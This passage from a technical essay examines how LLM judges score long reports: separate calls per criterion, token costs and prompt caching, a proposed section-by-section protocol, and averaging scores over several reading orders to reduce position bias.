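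In 16 of the 27 comparisons between the two methods, the accuracies were within about five percentage points of each other. Seven comparisons were inconclusive, and four showed a significant difference. Using the whole rubric was more accurate for Luna and Gemini on essays by English learners, by about 6 points each. It was less accurate for Luna on long answers to questions, by 5.3 points, and for Gemini on assistant replies, by 4.5. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the two gains on essays remained significant in the main test.

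Even those gains may not reflect better reading, because a judge that merely became less strict would also have agreed with the human raters more often. Luna's accuracy on the essays rose from 14% to 20%, which is still very low, mainly because it scored the essays lower than the raters did. With the whole rubric, its average gap from the raters shrank from 1.28 levels to 1.05, and Gemini's shrank from 0.77 to 0.67.

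Rao and Callison-Burch measured agreement with human labels, not whether one criterion's score influenced another's. Separate calls can reduce that influence without making the scores more accurate. Sunkavalli found that they halved the halo effect in essay grading. The strength of the halo effect varied a lot between Sunkavalli's judges, with leftover correlations of 0.15 to 0.49, so some models probably benefit more than others. Separate calls seem worthwhile when the evaluator wants to report a score for each criterion. If only the overall score matters, one call per section is probably enough.

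Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini, and 1.2 times as much with DeepSeek, because most of the cost was in the replies, which cover every criterion with either method. The longest text on a graded scale had only 1,114 words, however. With sections of 5,000 tokens, the repeated input would be a larger share of the cost.

The order of the prompt can limit that cost. Many providers charge less for input that begins with the same text as a recent request, because they can reuse stored computations (prompt caching). Rao and Callison-Burch's prompts gave the criterion before the text, so Luna's cache usually covered only the fixed instructions and they paid for the text again each time. Domhan and Zhu put the document before the sentence to be judged, so every request about a document began with the same text. An evaluator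 who scores a long section on several criteria can also save money by putting the section first and the criterion last.

### What section scores miss

A judge that sees one section at a time can't detect that one section repeats another, or that a section on risks is missing. A judge that sees the whole document but grades only one small part may also miss such faults. Domhan and Zhu did not test how well their method finds inconsistent terminology and other errors that involve several sentences.

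Section scores can also reward a text for being thorough about the wrong subject. Chen and colleagues describe a response of about 12,000 tokens to a chemist who had asked how to simulate an electric field when a molecule's orientation is uncertain. The response covered software syntax and general background at length but gave the chemist's problem only a few sentences. Qwen3-Max, which judged the complete response, scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Judges that see one section at a time could easily overrate such a response too, because each background section may be accurate and clear. Each call should therefore include the original question.

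Delayed payoffs cause the opposite error. A slow second chapter of a mystery may deserve a low score by itself but contain the clue that makes the solution fair. A judge that scores the chapter in a fresh context can't account for this, and a fixed average of the chapter scores doesn't correct the error. An incremental judge could in principle raise the score after reading later chapters, which independent scoring doesn't allow.

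A plain average of chapter scores gives too little weight to the ending. If 11 chapters deserve an 8 and the last one deserves a 3, the average is 7.6, but many readers would be far more disappointed than that score implies. The evaluator could give the last chapter extra weight, but the right weight depends on the book, so judging the ending separately is more flexible.

A plain average also goes wrong when one section depends on another. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a weighted sum treats criteria as independent, which can give undeserved credit when they are not. Suppose section three of a market report overstates the market's size tenfold, and section seven bases a careful forecast on that figure. A judge that receives the figure as a fact may give section seven a 9. The evaluator could cap the accuracy score of any section that relies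 on a claim the judge has found to be wrong.

### A protocol for a report in 12 sections

The following protocol for a report of 60,000 tokens, in 12 sections of 5,000 each, combines these changes:

1. **Extract the facts.** A model reads each section separately and lists its definitions, figures, main claims and anything it promises to deliver later. It writes "the report puts the market at $2 billion" and not "the market is worth $2 billion", because the figure may be wrong. A second call deletes any praise or criticism.
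2. **Score each section in a fresh context.** The judge receives the original question, the rubric, up to 1,000 tokens of facts from earlier sections and the current section. The evaluator uses the same version of the same model throughout, because judges differ in strictness.
3. **Combine the scores by a fixed rule.** The evaluator chooses the rule, such as an average weighted by length, before seeing any scores.
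4. **Judge the structure separately.** A new call receives the whole report without the section scores. It looks for contradictions, repetition, missing topics, broken promises and a weak ending, and its score appears next to the section average.
5. **Audit a sample.** The judge scores a few sections again without the facts from earlier sections, and a person checks whether any change is justified, for example because a term is now undefined.

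The first step has to keep whatever the later steps will need. One of Xu and colleagues' tasks was to find the second-smallest number in a long list. Keeping only the second-smallest number from each chunk could lose the answer, so their system kept the two smallest from each. Similarly, a fact list for a novel should include unanswered questions, because the judge of a later chapter needs them to recognise a payoff.

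Keeping 12 separate lists also seems better than rewriting one running list. In *BooookScore*, human annotators marked 840 coherence errors in the summaries GPT-4 updated incrementally and 353 in those it merged from separate summaries. However, the merged summaries contained less detail, and a model that reads a late section by itself may not know who "he" is. By section 12, the facts from 11 sections also have to share only 1,000 tokens, or about 90 per section.

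For the audit, suppose two scores of the same section typically differ by 0.7 points by chance. With three sections from each of 20 reports, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.09, or somewhat more if sections from the same report shift together. A consistent shift of 0.3 points would be distinguishable from chance.

Scoring the sections takes 12 × (5,000 + 1,000) = 72,000 tokens of input, leaving aside the question and rubric. If the judge instead reread the report from the beginning up to the current section each time, it would read

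$$5{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 12) = 390{,}000$$

tokens. The gap widens quickly with length. With 40 sections, the totals are 240,000 and 4.1 million.

The extraction and the structural judgement each require reading the whole report once, which raises the full protocol's total from 72,000 tokens to about 192,000. If the judge also scored four criteria in separate calls, the total would be about 408,000, slightly more than rereading everything with one call per section would use.

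Prompt caching makes rereading cheaper, because 330,000 of the 390,000 tokens repeat text from an earlier call. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price (a hypothetical discount), rereading would cost the same as 93,000 ordinary tokens. A 25% surcharge for storing text, which OpenAI applied in Rao and Callison-Burch's runs, would raise this to 108,000. Cost is then a weak reason to use a fact list. The better reasons are that the judge has less to read and that the quality of the opening has fewer ways to influence it.

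The protocol as a whole is an untested proposal. Yang and Jin tested taking a plain average of independent scores, though every procedure they tried agreed poorly with readers. The tests of separate criteria used short texts. The fact lists without verdicts, the separate score for structure, the audit and the particular token limits are suggestions.

### Reading the sections in several orders

Suppose the evaluator prefers to keep the incremental procedure, perhaps because it produces a single critique of the whole document. If the sections make sense in any order, the judge can read them forwards and then backwards, starting afresh each time, and the evaluator can average the two final scores. The table shows the weight of each section in a ten-section document when the judge moves its running score by a constant step of 0.1:

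| Reading | Section 1 | Section 2 | Section 5 | Section 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.387 | 0.043 | 0.059 | 0.100 |
| Reverse | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.066 | 0.387 |
| Average of the two | 0.244 | 0.067 | 0.062 | 0.244 |
| Average of ten rotations | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Averaging the scores from the forward and reverse readings gives the first and last sections equal weight, but each still counts about four times as much as the fifth. A terrible fifth section would lower the report's score too little in both readings.

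Rotating the sections gives each one the same average weight. The judge reads a ten-section document ten times, first in the order 1 to 10, then 2 to 10 followed by 1, then 3 to 10 followed by 1 and 2, and so on, so every section occupies every position once. Because the ten position weights add up to 1, each section's average weight is exactly 0.1. This holds for any set of position weights, not just those from a constant step. It also holds when the running score pulls the next section's score toward itself with a constant strength $b$, because that pull changes the running score just as a smaller step would.

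Rotations don't correct the scores of individual sections, which the judge may still pull towards what came before. They also keep most neighbouring sections together. Section six follows section five in nine of the ten readings, so if section five is brilliant, section six will nearly always look worse by comparison.

A better set of ten orders, called a Williams design, avoids this. The first order is 1, 2, 10, 3, 9, 4, 8, 5, 7, 6. Each later order adds 1 to every number in the previous one, with 10 becoming 1. Each section then occupies every position once and directly follows every other section once, using the same amount of computation as ten rotations. Random orders are easier to produce but less exact. With ten random orders and steps of 0.1, a section's average weight would typically differ from 0.1 by about 0.03.

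Reading a document in several orders is hard to justify in most cases because it takes so much more input. For a document with ten sections of 5,000 tokens each and a carried state of 1,000 tokens, ten readings take 600,000 tokens of input. Scoring each section once in a fresh context takes 60,000, and a plain average of those scores already weights the sections equally. The documents that can be reordered safely are mostly those best suited to independent scoring. Using several orders is more useful as an occasional check, or for a judge that has to compare the sections.

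### How much averaging over orders gains

*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) examines predictions for which the order of the evidence should not matter. It shows that averaging the predictions from different orders does at least as well, on average, as using one order picked at random, provided that every order preserves the task.

A similar rule holds for scores. If the judge gives the scores $S_1, \ldots, S_m$ in $m$ orders, with average $\bar{S}$, and the document deserves $q$, then

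$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{g=1}^{m} (S_g - q)^2 = (\bar{S} - q)^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{g=1}^{m} (S_g - \bar{S})^2$$

The incremental judge in the original factory example gave the report a 7 in one order and a 6 in the other, when a fair average was 5.8. The squared errors are 1.44 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.74. Averaging the two scores gives 6.5, which has a squared error of 0.49, a reduction of 0.25. Averaging removes only the part of the error that varies between the orders. The averaged score is still 0.7 points too high because both orders put the excellent section at one end.

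Chlon and colleagues measured mostly small gains from averaging over orders. Qwen2.5-7B answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark after seeing eight example questions, in 16 random orders. Averaging its probabilities over the orders lowered the loss from 0.7235 to 0.7212. Accuracy was 69.9% for a single order and 70.1% with averaging, which was not a significant difference. Of the 359 questions that the averaged prediction got wrong, the model had got 319 wrong in every order.

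The gains varied more when the model had to answer factual questions from 3 to 60 passages of evidence. Averaging lowered the loss by 0.104 per token for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B. The models in these tests are small and old, and none graded a document. An evaluator can estimate the gain for a particular judge by scoring a few documents in several orders and seeing how much the scores vary.

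### When the order carries meaning

Chlon and colleagues warn against averaging for chronology and other tasks where the order is part of the content. In one experiment, they changed the position numbers inside Qwen2.5-7B so that the model could no longer tell which example came first. This cut the variation between orders to about a twentieth and barely raised the loss in a task where the order was irrelevant. But when the first example had a special role, the loss rose from 0.12 to 0.66 because the change removed information the model needed.

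Hamilton and colleagues shuffled the chapters of the novels they used. When the task covered only a short early part of the book, shuffling made the models worse at summarising the plot and at giving each character's last known location. It had an inconsistent effect on the models' estimates of how much time had passed in the story. This is weak evidence that order doesn't matter, because the estimates were about as good when the models received only the title and author.

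The other two results are less clear than they look. A model summarising the first quarter of a shuffled novel has to work out which chapters belong to that quarter, and some of the decline may come from this extra task. Hamilton and colleagues also compared each model's answers with its own chapter-by-chapter answers rather than with human answers. The study tested understanding, so it doesn't show how shuffling changes a judge's assessment of a book's quality. But a judge that can no longer track where the characters are can hardly assess the plot, and it might treat the confusion as a fault in the writing.

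An argument suffers in the same way when its conclusion comes before its premises. For some reports, the evaluator can compromise by keeping the introduction and conclusion in place and rotating the sections between them. This gives the middle sections equal weight but doesn't change the weight of the introduction. With seven sections and steps of 0.1, the introduction would still account for 53% of the final score and each of the five middle sections for about 7%.

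When comparing two documents, an evaluator can always swap their order without changing either text. Chen and colleagues did this with pairs of creative texts and pairs of medical reviews. On the creative texts, swapping the order reversed the judge's preference in anywhere from 10.6% of pairs (Kimi-K2.6) to 78.7% (GPT-4o-mini). Averaging the two verdicts turns each reversal into a tie.

However, a stable preference isn't necessarily correct. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its preference on 62.0% of the creative pairs, far more often than Kimi-K2.6, yet it agreed with the human experts slightly more often (58.4% against 55.9%).
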